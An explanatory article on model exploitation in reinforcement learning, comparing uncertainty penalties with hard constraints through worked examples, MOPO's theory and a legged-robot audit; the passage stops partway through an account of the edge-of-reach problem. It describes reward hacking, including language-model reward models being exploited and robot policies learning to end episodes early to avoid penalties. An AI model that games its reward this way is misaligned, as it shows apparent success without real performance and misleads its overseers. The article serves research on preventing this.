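# Soft penalties and hard constraints against the exploitation of model errors in reinforcement learning

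## What is model exploitation, and what are the two kinds of remedy?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time, called the return. Practice in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so engineers often fit a predictive model to recorded data and train the agent against that model. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour the model scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. *Model exploitation* occurs when the agent gains predicted return from the model's errors without a corresponding gain in real performance.

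Engineers have two kinds of remedy. A *soft penalty* subtracts from the reward whenever the agent does something uncertain, unusual or forbidden, but the agent can still do it. Hard methods rule the behaviour out, either by accepting only solutions that meet a stated condition, however much reward a breach would bring, or by building the agent so that it cannot produce the behaviour.

### The basic terms

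Suppose an electric car drives itself home. The *state* is everything relevant to the next decision, including the car's location, the traffic and the battery charge. An *action* is a choice of road and speed, and the *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the score after each step, here 1 on arrival and 0 before. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards of the whole drive, with later rewards counting for less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting alone makes the car prefer the quicker road. States, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another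 make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

A policy also settles where the car spends its time. The *occupancy measure* records this as a distribution over pairs of state and action, in the form that *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) uses:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one. The expected return of a policy is the average reward under its occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. When training changes the policy, it also changes the occupancy measure, so a predictor that was accurate on the roads the car used to take may be inaccurate on the roads it takes now.

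### Two kinds of learned model

A *dynamics model*, or world model, predicts the next state, such as how long the ring road will take at five o'clock or how much charge the hill will use. Engineers typically fit it to observed transitions by maximum likelihood, and the agent then practises on drives that the model generates. A *reward model* predicts the reward. It is useful when nobody can write the reward as a formula, especially in training language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a model to the comparisons, and the model's output serves as the reward.

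In both cases, the model is trained to minimise prediction error on recorded data, while the agent is trained to maximise reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch first among the limitations of learning with a dynamics model. *RENEW* (2026) describes how the policy then finds transitions that the model misestimates and collects high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), a robotics paper, treats this as the typical outcome. When an agent exploits a reward model, its score keeps rising while actual quality stalls and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds this pattern across model sizes and training methods.

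### Why maximisation selects errors

Model exploitation can happen even when the model is unbiased. Suppose three roads home each take 30 minutes, and the model predicts 30.4, 28.9 and 30.7. Its errors average zero. The car takes the second road because it has the lowest predicted time, but that prediction is lowest only because the model underestimated it, so the car arrives 1.1 minutes later than predicted.

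If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of one minute, the road that looks fastest among three equally fast roads will take, on average, 0.85 minutes longer than estimated. With ten such roads the average disappointment is about 1.5 minutes, with thirty about 2, and with a thousand about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that selection causes this disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. Real differences between the options reduce it, though more slowly than that paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) found that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as in the original paper. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the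 time.

A policy search tests a model more severely than a choice among three roads, because it compares an enormous number of behaviours. However, assuming that the errors are independent makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. A model that underestimates the travel time on every road by five minutes is badly wrong, but the choice is unaffected because the ranking stays the same. Errors do harm when they differ from one option to the next, and learned models make many such errors because they tend to be least accurate where data are thin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a reward model's average estimation error matters less than the loss of true utility at the particular output the optimiser selects.

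*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how much those quantities can differ. A language model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and a spurious feature a weight of 0.4. The odd answer gets the highest reward because it leads the best answer on the spurious feature by more than 0.75. The reward looks sound on ordinary output, because the better of the two common answers also scores higher, but strong optimisation moves probability towards the odd one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a starker case, in which no policy has any true effect but the model still predicts a positive gain from the policy it recommends.

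*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a dynamics model as exploitable if there are two policies such that one performs better in reality and the other performs better in the model. It proves that, on any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy, a model is unexploitable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or if all the policies perform equally well in reality or in the model. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. The theorem extends a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on reward functions.

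This result establishes that a harmful swap exists, but not whether training will make it or how much return would be lost. For rewards between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that are off by at most δ (in total variation distance), the same paper bounds the size of a swap by roughly δ/(1 − γ)². That is 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a one per cent model error would allow a swap of 100, the entire range of possible returns. The bound shows why long horizons are dangerous, though it is loose and actual losses may be far smaller.

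Short plans can be safe enough. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated task, Acrobot Swingup, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper says this is probably because the method looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step, so new observations keep correcting the plan. Model exploitation is a strong tendency, but its strength depends on how long the agent relies on the model between observations of the environment.

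### Remedies from soft to hard

The remedies form a range. In the car's case they look like this:

| Remedy | Applied to the car | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Each unit of charge costs a set amount of reward | None on charge used |
| Penalty with an adjusted multiplier | The price of charge rises until average use fits the battery | On average, once the price has settled |
| Limit on an expected cost | Only policies whose average use fits the battery count as solutions | On average |
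| Limit at every step | The car never exceeds the posted speed | Always, if the enforcement is exact; otherwise with high probability |
| Structural restriction | A governor makes higher speeds impossible | Always, in training too if the governor is present there |

A fixed penalty replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the penalised quantity and λ, the *penalty weight*, is the reward subtracted per unit of c. The designer chooses λ in advance. The penalty does not limit c directly, so the agent will still choose the penalised behaviour whenever it adds more predicted reward than the penalty subtracts. Researchers often call adding such terms *reward shaping*. This differs from potential-based shaping, where the added reward is a difference in some potential function between successive states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*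 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty weight that is adjusted during training. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual rule, λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where C is the policy's expected cost, d the permitted amount and η a step size. If the car uses 12 units of charge on average against a budget of 8, and η is 0.05, each update raises λ by 0.2. Once average use falls below 8, λ decreases. The policy can break the limit while λ is still too low, and adjusting λ too sharply makes the policy needlessly conservative. Bista therefore warns against mistaking this method for a hard safety filter.

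The multiplier is used to solve a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the task is to maximise expected return subject to a limit on expected cumulative cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations in the field. The limit is a hard constraint on policies, since no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it. But it applies only to the expected cost, so a single drive can still exceed it. For example, a car whose average consumption just fits the battery will run flat on some evenings.

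*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. In its toy problem, each step to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, until the agent goes right. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and stops, with exactly 5 damage in each episode. If only *expected* damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average reward and average damage are also 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about 16% have 10 units or more. *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Bouvier, 2024) classes CMDP methods as soft constraints because they don't guarantee that the policy will respect the constraint, and reserves "hard" for limits that permit no violation.

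A constraint can also limit the *probability* of any violation, a middle ground between limiting the average and ruling violations out. Designers can sometimes enforce such a limit through an expected-cost limit with a well-chosen cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, over T + 1 steps, where δ is the allowed probability of a violation, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. For a drive of 100 steps and δ = 0.01, this permits an average of 0.01 unsafe steps per drive, so at most one drive in a hundred can contain any. The cost limit is stricter than the probability limit. It rules out, for example, a policy that goes wrong on only one drive in two hundred but then stays unsafe for fifty steps. With discounting, meeting the cost limit ensures the probability limit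 only approximately, unless the designer tightens the constraint.

A limit at every step requires c(s, a) ≤ ξ with probability one at each moment, where ξ is the threshold. Engineers can enforce it with a *safety filter*, a component between the policy and the environment that passes allowed actions and changes the others, often by *projection*, which substitutes the closest allowed action. To enforce a speed limit, the filter needs little more than a speedometer and a map. To ensure that a robot never runs out of charge, it has to predict the consequences of an action. Bouvier notes that projection layers of this sort need a precise model of the robot's dynamics, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. If engineers supply a learned model instead, the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

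Structural restrictions make certain behaviour impossible, however high its predicted or real reward, so no action needs to be intercepted. The speed governor is one example. Another is an action mask, which removes forbidden options from the agent's list before it chooses. However, the designer must be able to describe the unwanted behaviour in terms of actions or features of the environment, which is easy for excessive speed but hard for a misleading answer from a chatbot.

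### Forbidden behaviour and suspected error

A penalty can have either of two targets, and the arguments about penalties differ for each. In Bista's standard example, a collision carries a penalty of −100. An agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its value estimates are poor. The designer knows that collisions are bad, can usually tell when one has happened, and only has to decide how large the penalty should be or whether to forbid collisions outright.

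*Minimax Model Learning* (2021) also uses a penalty of −100, but for a different purpose. It describes a version of MOReL, a method for learning from recorded data, applied to balancing a pendulum. The method compares the main dynamics model's predictions with those of four additional models. If any of the four differs from the main model by more than a threshold, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives this penalty, which was chosen to be well below any reward in the task. The penalty applies because the models disagree, not because the state itself is bad. Their disagreement serves as an *uncertainty estimate*, u, a computed guess at how wrong the model may be.

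When the target is a known offence, a large enough penalty may prevent it as well as a ban would, and counting offences shows whether it has. When the target is suspected model error, raising the penalty has no effect where all the models agree but are wrong, because u is close to zero there. A hard rule against every uncertain state also keeps the agent out of good states that the data happened to miss. The target does not determine whether a remedy is soft or hard. MOReL uses both kinds against suspected error: its −100 is a penalty, while the forced end of the episode is a restriction built into the training environment, which stops the agent from gaining reward by continuing into the region where the models disagree.

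## Why can a large model error outweigh a penalty?

An optimiser compares only total scores, so an option that the model overrates by enough can win despite its penalty. To see when this happens, write the true value of an option x as r(x) and the model's error as e(x), so that the predicted value is r(x) + e(x). The option can be a single action, a route home or an entire policy. A penalised optimiser chooses the option with the highest score

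r(x) + e(x) − λu(x)

where u(x) is the uncertainty estimate and λ the penalty weight. Against an alternative that the model knows perfectly, a bad option wins whenever its error exceeds its penalty plus its real disadvantage.

### Two bounds

The penalty does come with a guarantee, provided that |e| ≤ λu at every option the policy can reach. Call the chosen option x̂ and compare it with any alternative x. The penalty on x̂ cancels any overestimate, so the true value of x̂ is at least its score. That score is at least as high as the score of x, because the optimiser preferred x̂. And the score of x is at least r(x) − 2λu(x), since the error can lower it by λu(x) and the penalty lowers it by λu(x) again. Therefore

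r(x̂) ≥ r(x) − 2λu(x)

The factor of two is a worst case. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that an optimiser of this kind incurs a loss only by underestimating the alternative. In the notation here, the loss is at most λu(x) − e(x), which reaches 2λu(x) only if the model underestimates x by the most the condition allows. The guarantee is therefore tight whenever the model's uncertainty is low for one good option, however high it is for the bad ones.

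However, the condition has to hold for every available option. If it fails at the chosen option x̂, the possible loss grows by e(x̂) − λu(x̂), the part of the error that the penalty doesn't cover, and nothing in the method limits that amount.

A hard constraint gives a different bound. Suppose the optimiser picks the option with the highest predicted value from an allowed set K. At worst, the model overestimates the value of that option by the largest |e| in K and underestimates the value of the best option in K by the same amount. The chosen option is therefore worse than the best option in K by at most twice the largest |e| in K. Errors outside K don't affect this bound, however large they are.

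This bound is useful only if the errors are small throughout K, since one badly overrated member can lead to a bad choice. K must also contain a good option, because the bound does not cover better options outside it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* gives a version for dynamics models, in which the possible overestimate of return grows with the worst prediction error in the region where the agent uses the model, summed over the length of the plan.

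Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, prove a related result for policies learned from recorded data. Their filter accepts a pair of state and action only if its estimated frequency in the data exceeds a threshold, and it values everything else at zero, the lowest possible value in their setting. The learned policy then performs comparably to the best policy that has at most a small probability of leaving the accepted region. The result depends on an accurate estimate of how often the state and action occur together. Several earlier methods checked only how often the recorded agent took an action *in a given state*. If a state appears only once in the data, the action recorded there passes that test, because the agent took it on every recorded visit. In the small test problems of Liu and colleagues, such methods at first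 succeeded less often as the dataset grew, because rare and misleading transitions began to appear.

### Four plans and three failures

A small example shows how the two remedies can fail. Plan A is a familiar route, plan B is a less familiar but better one, and plans C and D are poor routes that the model overrates. The last three columns give the penalised scores.

| Plan | True value | Error | Predicted value | u | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 12 |
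|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 30 | 32 | 5 | 22 | 7 | −28 |
| D | 1 | 14 | 15 | 0.5 | 14 | 12.5 | 9 |

With plan D set aside for now, the penalised optimiser picks C, which is worth only 2, for any λ below 4.4, and picks A for any λ above 4.4. It never picks B, the best plan, because B beats A only if λ is below 3 and beats C only if λ is above 4.75. Under the hard rule "u at most 1", which excludes C, the optimiser picks B. A penalty can also fail, at every λ, to select the plan that a limit on an average cost would select.

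If the error on C were 300 instead of 30, the rule would still pick B, but the penalty weight λ needed to prevent C from being chosen would rise from 4.4 to 58.4. A designer who doesn't know the size of the worst error can't work out in advance how large λ needs to be.

Suppose the choices also include plan D, which has a large error but a u of only 0.5. The hard rule admits D and picks it, because its predicted value of 15 is the highest left, but its true value is 1. The penalised optimiser also picks D for λ between about 3.8 and 10, and returns to A above 10. A hard rule with a threshold below 0.5 would also return to A. With D included, no setting of λ or the threshold picks B.

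Three failures are at work here:

- *The error outbids the penalty.* Plan C wins at λ = 2 even though its uncertainty estimate is high, because the price on that uncertainty is too low. A higher price would fix this, and so would a hard rule.
- *The estimate misses the error.* Plan D has nearly half the error of plan C but a tenth of the uncertainty. This misleads a hard rule as easily as a penalty.
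- *The penalty is so large that good options are lost.* At λ = 12 plan B scores 1, well below A, although it is the best plan and the model is nearly right about it. A hard rule with too strict a threshold loses B too.

Raising λ to prevent the first two failures causes the third. λ must be at least 28 for the condition |e| ≤ λu to hold at plan D. The bound then guarantees that the chosen plan is no worse than A, which has no uncertainty. But it guarantees only that the chosen plan is at most 56 worse than B, and 56 is more than any of the values involved.

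### The theorem behind MOPO

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the penalty bound for whole policies. Its method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data and cannot collect more, so it cannot use new experience to correct the model's mistakes.

Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model. The proof starts from an exact relation:

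Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ)]

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits *inside the model*. At each one, G compares the policy's average true future return from the next states that the model predicts with its average from those that would really follow. A small prediction error can matter a great deal if the predicted state leads to a much higher or lower return than the real one.

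Computing G requires knowing the true returns, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, c · d(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)). T̂(s, a) and T(s, a) are the predicted and real distributions of the next state, d is a distance between them, and c limits how much return can depend on the difference. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, c can be r_max/(1 − γ). The distance d is then the most that the average of a function of the next state, with values between −1 and 1, can differ between the two distributions.

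An *admissible error estimator* is a function u that satisfies

d(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)) ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and action a

It is not enough for u to be right on average, or right on the recorded data. With such an estimator and λ = γc, every policy satisfies

J(π) ≥ E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ))]

The left side is the true return. The right side is the penalised return in the learned model, which an agent can compute without interacting with the real environment. Maximising the right side raises a lower bound on the true return.

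The main theorem then compares the resulting policy π̂ with every other policy:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π) for every π

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along the path of π in the model. This is the bound r(x) − 2λu(x) again, with policies as the options. One consequence is that π̂ should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is likely to be accurate along that policy's usual paths. Another is that, for any uncertainty budget δ, π̂ is at most 2λδ worse than the best policy with ε(π) ≤ δ. The designer doesn't have to choose δ, because the result holds for all budgets at once.

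The theorem also indicates how large the penalty coefficient λ must be. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, λ is 99. If the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next state, d is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.98, almost twice the largest possible reward for a step.

Such a large penalty is necessary in the worst case because the agent incurs it only once but may collect rewards from the error for the rest of the episode. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and its estimated uncertainty is low after the jump, so only the jump is penalized. Those rewards are worth 99 when the agent takes the action. A penalty of 10 on the jump is ten times the reward for a single step but much less than 99, so the agent will still take the action. MOReL would prevent this by ending the episode, but Yu and colleagues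 point out that leaving it open may help because the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

### The estimate used in practice

The method that Yu and colleagues tested doesn't have an admissible estimator. They separately train several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it. Their u is the largest of these predicted spreads. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune λ by hand, setting it higher if u underestimates the true error and lower if u overestimates it.

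Tuning λ can correct the overall scale of u but not errors in u that vary from plan to plan. If u is ten times too small for one plan and about right for another, no single λ suits both. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the size of ensemble disagreement also depends on the task, so a λ that works on one task may be wrong for the next.

The predicted spread is also an *aleatoric* estimate, meaning that it measures randomness in the outcomes rather than the model's lack of knowledge. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only this kind of estimate. A traffic light that is red half the time produces a wide spread even if the model has learned its behaviour perfectly. On a road with no recorded trips, each network may predict a narrow spread around a wrong answer. Disagreement between the networks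 reflects lack of knowledge, or *epistemic* uncertainty, so it is closer to what the theorem requires. But it is still a proxy, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* relies on it under the assumption that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that prediction error away from the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. This is a good reason to use an uncertainty estimate as a proxy for error, but high correlation is a much weaker condition than admissibility. Across the four plans above, the correlation between error and u is 0.88, yet plan D still makes the rule fail.

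*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that MOPO can in principle be made provably correct with a penalty on the order of the largest possible return wherever there are no data. At γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, that is about 100 for a single step. A penalty this large nearly bans actions that are missing from the data, whether they are good or bad.

The gap between theorem and practice remains. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the largest predicted standard deviation as its u. It warns that predicted returns and uncertainties may not match the true dynamics away from the data, and that uncertainty penalties require careful tuning. Experiments are needed to show how well such penalties work despite these problems.

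### What later theory adds

Later work placed these penalties within a general theory of *pessimism*, the practice of ranking options by a cautious estimate of their value. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split a policy's loss into the effect of errors along its own path, the effect of errors along the optimal policy's path, and a remainder that is zero if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Errors along the policy's own path are the dangerous ones because the same data produced both the errors and the policy. A valid penalty removes their contribution, leaving a loss of at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path in the real environment.

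Jin and colleagues place a condition on the penalty that resembles admissibility but may fail for some draws of the data. With a probability of at least 1 − ξ over the draw, the penalty must exceed the error in the estimated value at every state, action and step. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they also show how to calculate such a penalty, though only for *linear* Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. In the simplest case, where every pair of state and action has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data at that step and β is a constant set by the theory. A pair with 99 records receives a tenth of the penalty of a pair with none. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their worst case in linear Markov decision processes by more than a factor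 that depends on the number of features and the length of the episode.

Jiang and Xie note that valid uncertainty estimates for every state and action are hard to obtain beyond the linear case, as with neural networks. A common shortcut applies the linear formula to a network's last layer, which breaks the guarantee. They describe an alternative that needs neither u nor λ. It keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose worst return across those models is highest. If the true model is among them, no policy's worst-case score can exceed its true value, so plan D would score at most 1. This method is hard to compute because each candidate policy requires its own search for the model that gives it the lowest return.

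Pessimism is also not always best. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares rules for making a single choice among k options, given a fixed number of past observations of each. The rules subtract a margin for uncertainty, ignore uncertainty, or add a margin. In the worst case over all problems, all three are as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor, but they differ on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option. It does badly if the data cover only bad ones, because the good options then have a larger margin subtracted.

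Xiao and colleagues still find a reason to favour the pessimistic rule, because optimism wins under narrower conditions. If the m of k options with plentiful data are chosen at random, the probability that the pessimistic rule has a smaller bound on its loss than the optimistic rule is at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. With ten options, that minimum is 90% if one has plentiful data and 99.6% if five do. The calculation compares bounds, not actual losses, and real datasets rarely cover options at random. A company's records, for instance, mostly cover what it already does.

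*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a penalty making an agent miss a good option. One of two slot machines pays out half the time, and all the data come from that machine. The ensemble's uncertainty about the other machine is about ten times as high. If λ is large enough, the agent plays the familiar machine for all 100 rounds, even if the other one always pays. An agent trained without the penalty, on the whole range of models in the ensemble, learns to try the unfamiliar machine briefly and then settle on the better one. It does slightly worse than the penalised agent if the unfamiliar machine is bad and much better if it is good. This solution assumes that a trial does no serious damage and that the agent can change its behaviour after seeing the result, and neither assumption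 holds if the unfamiliar option might wreck the robot.

A large penalty doesn't necessarily exclude good options, however. If every plan in the table had the same u, the penalty would leave their ranking unchanged at any λ, because only differences in the penalty between plans can affect the ranking. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that must transfer what they learned to new situations related to the old ones by a symmetry, such as a rotation. Value estimates can be far too low without harming the transfer, as long as they respect the symmetry and the best action's value stays sufficiently above the others. Mildly pessimistic estimates that break the symmetry can do worse. The proofs assume infinitely wide neural networks, but the pattern also appeared with ordinary networks in a simulated two-jointed arm, which trained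 in four orientations and was tested in others. Performance stayed close to optimal when the estimates were symmetric, even with pessimism of ten times the maximum return, but fell with increasing pessimism when they were asymmetric. Recorded data rarely cover all orientations equally, so a penalty based on coverage can easily be asymmetric.

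## What happened when policies were trained against uncertainty penalties?

MOPO's guarantee holds only if the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, which engineers cannot verify for a neural network. They usually use the disagreement within an ensemble as the estimate and hope that it is close enough. On one four-legged robot, some policies trained this way walked, while others stood still, fell every time, or learned to end their training episodes as quickly as possible.

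### Penalties on a walking robot

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The simulator is a neural network with five output heads that each predict the robot's next state. Policy training subtracts the disagreement between the heads from the reward. The developers had released a trained copy of the simulator, a policy and 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the simulator from this recording, trained policies in both the rebuilt and released versions, and tested them in a separate physics simulation. In that simulation, the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so a competent policy could pass the test.

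A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes. Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although their imagined returns were higher, at 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 against 2.07. Each rebuilt simulator had only one head, so there was no disagreement between heads to penalise, and these runs show what happened without an uncertainty penalty. The recording contained no falls, and the rebuilt simulators had not learned to predict them, with at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ending in a fall. The

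 policies' imagined states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

Singh then rebuilt the simulator with five heads on the same data, so that the penalty could take effect, and trained two policies. One stood still and ignored its commands, and the other fell in every episode. The new simulator predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about step 17, which was the opposite of the earlier simulators' fault.

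A third attempt used far more data, 6 million transitions from the physics simulation. Singh scored policies by how closely they followed their commands, a measure on which the developers' policy scores 0.94 and standing still scores 0.07. Over 2,000 training updates, the new policy's score fell from 0.017 to zero, and its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode immediately.

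When the uncertainty penalty exceeds the reward for walking, a policy can score higher by ending the episode early. Suppose walking earns 1 per step and the penalty is 1.5 per step. Without discounting, a 100-step walk scores −50, while an episode that ends after one step scores −0.5. Ending the episode is then the best choice available if doing so carries little penalty of its own. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, is the usual response to model exploitation, but it makes ending early more attractive. The average disagreement between the new simulators' heads was 1.08 to 2.04 while the developers' policy walked inside them, compared with 0.46 in the released simulator, so the same λ made the penalty for walking two to four times as large.

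A further experiment fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator, which had produced walking policies, on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, but 13 stopped producing policies that walked. Disagreement between the heads rose in most copies. It was better than the eight-step error at ranking the copies by how well their policies walked, but no measure reliably distinguished the failed copies from the others. Singh suggests that the penalty may have made walking harder to learn, but did not test this. Disagreement may also just reflect how far a copy had moved from the original.

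These failures are weaker evidence against penalties than they look. A single independent author did the audit without a physical robot, and nobody has reproduced it. Singh built the physics simulation by hand and trained most policies for only 500 updates. Singh also admits two mistakes in the simulators trained on 6 million transitions: the training scaled the state variables differently from the original, and it covered only about a tenth of the data. The released simulator used the same kind of penalty and its policies did walk, though the best ones still fell in 31% to 45% of episodes in the main tests. The audit shows that a penalty may not compensate for a poor simulator, but it cannot isolate the penalty's effect because the simulators also differed in their data and training.

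### Right order, wrong size

The audit also measured how well the heads' disagreement matched the released simulator's actual errors. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of +0.90 after 100 predicted steps. Part of this correlation arises because errors grow along any imagined run, so anything else that grows will correlate with them. When Singh compared errors within the same run and at the same step, the correlation was still +0.42.

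The disagreement was far too small as an estimate of the standard deviation of the errors. If such an estimate is well calibrated and errors are normally distributed, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. With the disagreement as the estimate, only 4.6% did. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step, 31 times after 100 steps and 42 times after 368.

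Tuning a single λ cannot correct a shortfall that grows over the run, because the right weight at step 100 is nearly five times the right weight at the first step.

Singh identified three causes:

- *The heads are too similar.* They share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident.
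- *The simulator keeps pulling them together.* After each step it feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, so the disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step of divergence. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.
- *The disagreement is too small from the start.* Even after one step, the squared error was 174 times what the disagreement implied.

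Rescaling with a separate multiplier for each number of steps, fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth, brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68%, but large errors remained more common than predicted. At 100 steps, two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. The released simulator may have trained on these same episodes, so its calibration on new data could be worse. Nobody has yet tested whether a recalibrated penalty would produce better walking.

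Each head also predicts its own spread, the kind of estimate that MOPO uses. Here the training method ruined it. The method draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the observed outcome y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance one. The loss is lowest at σ = 0, however noisy the data are. In the released simulator the predicted spread was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. The robot's penalty ignores this number, so it did no damage, but a penalty based on it would have been close to zero everywhere.

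### Values that training never corrects

Elsewhere, uncertainty penalties have produced high scores, especially on D4RL, a set of benchmarks for learning from recorded data. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the penalties succeed there for the reason the theory gives. They replaced the learned dynamics model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. If model errors were the only problem, the results should have improved.

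The policies mostly collapsed. With perfect dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and a later method called MOBILE all become zero, and the three methods become identical. The table gives scores for three simulated walking or running robots, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The dataset names describe the skill of the policies that collected the data. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as an alternative method.

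| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
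| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The explanation lies in how these methods estimate future returns. They learn a value Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in state s, and update it by the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and π(s′) the action the policy would take there. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It works only if training also corrects the estimate at s′ at some point.

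To limit the build-up of model errors, the methods train on short imagined runs, often of one to five steps, that start from recorded states. Suppose the electric car practises on imagined drives of five minutes, each starting from a place in its records. The fault then develops as follows:

1. Some places are five minutes from the nearest recorded place and cannot be reached sooner by any route. These are *edge-of-reach* states.
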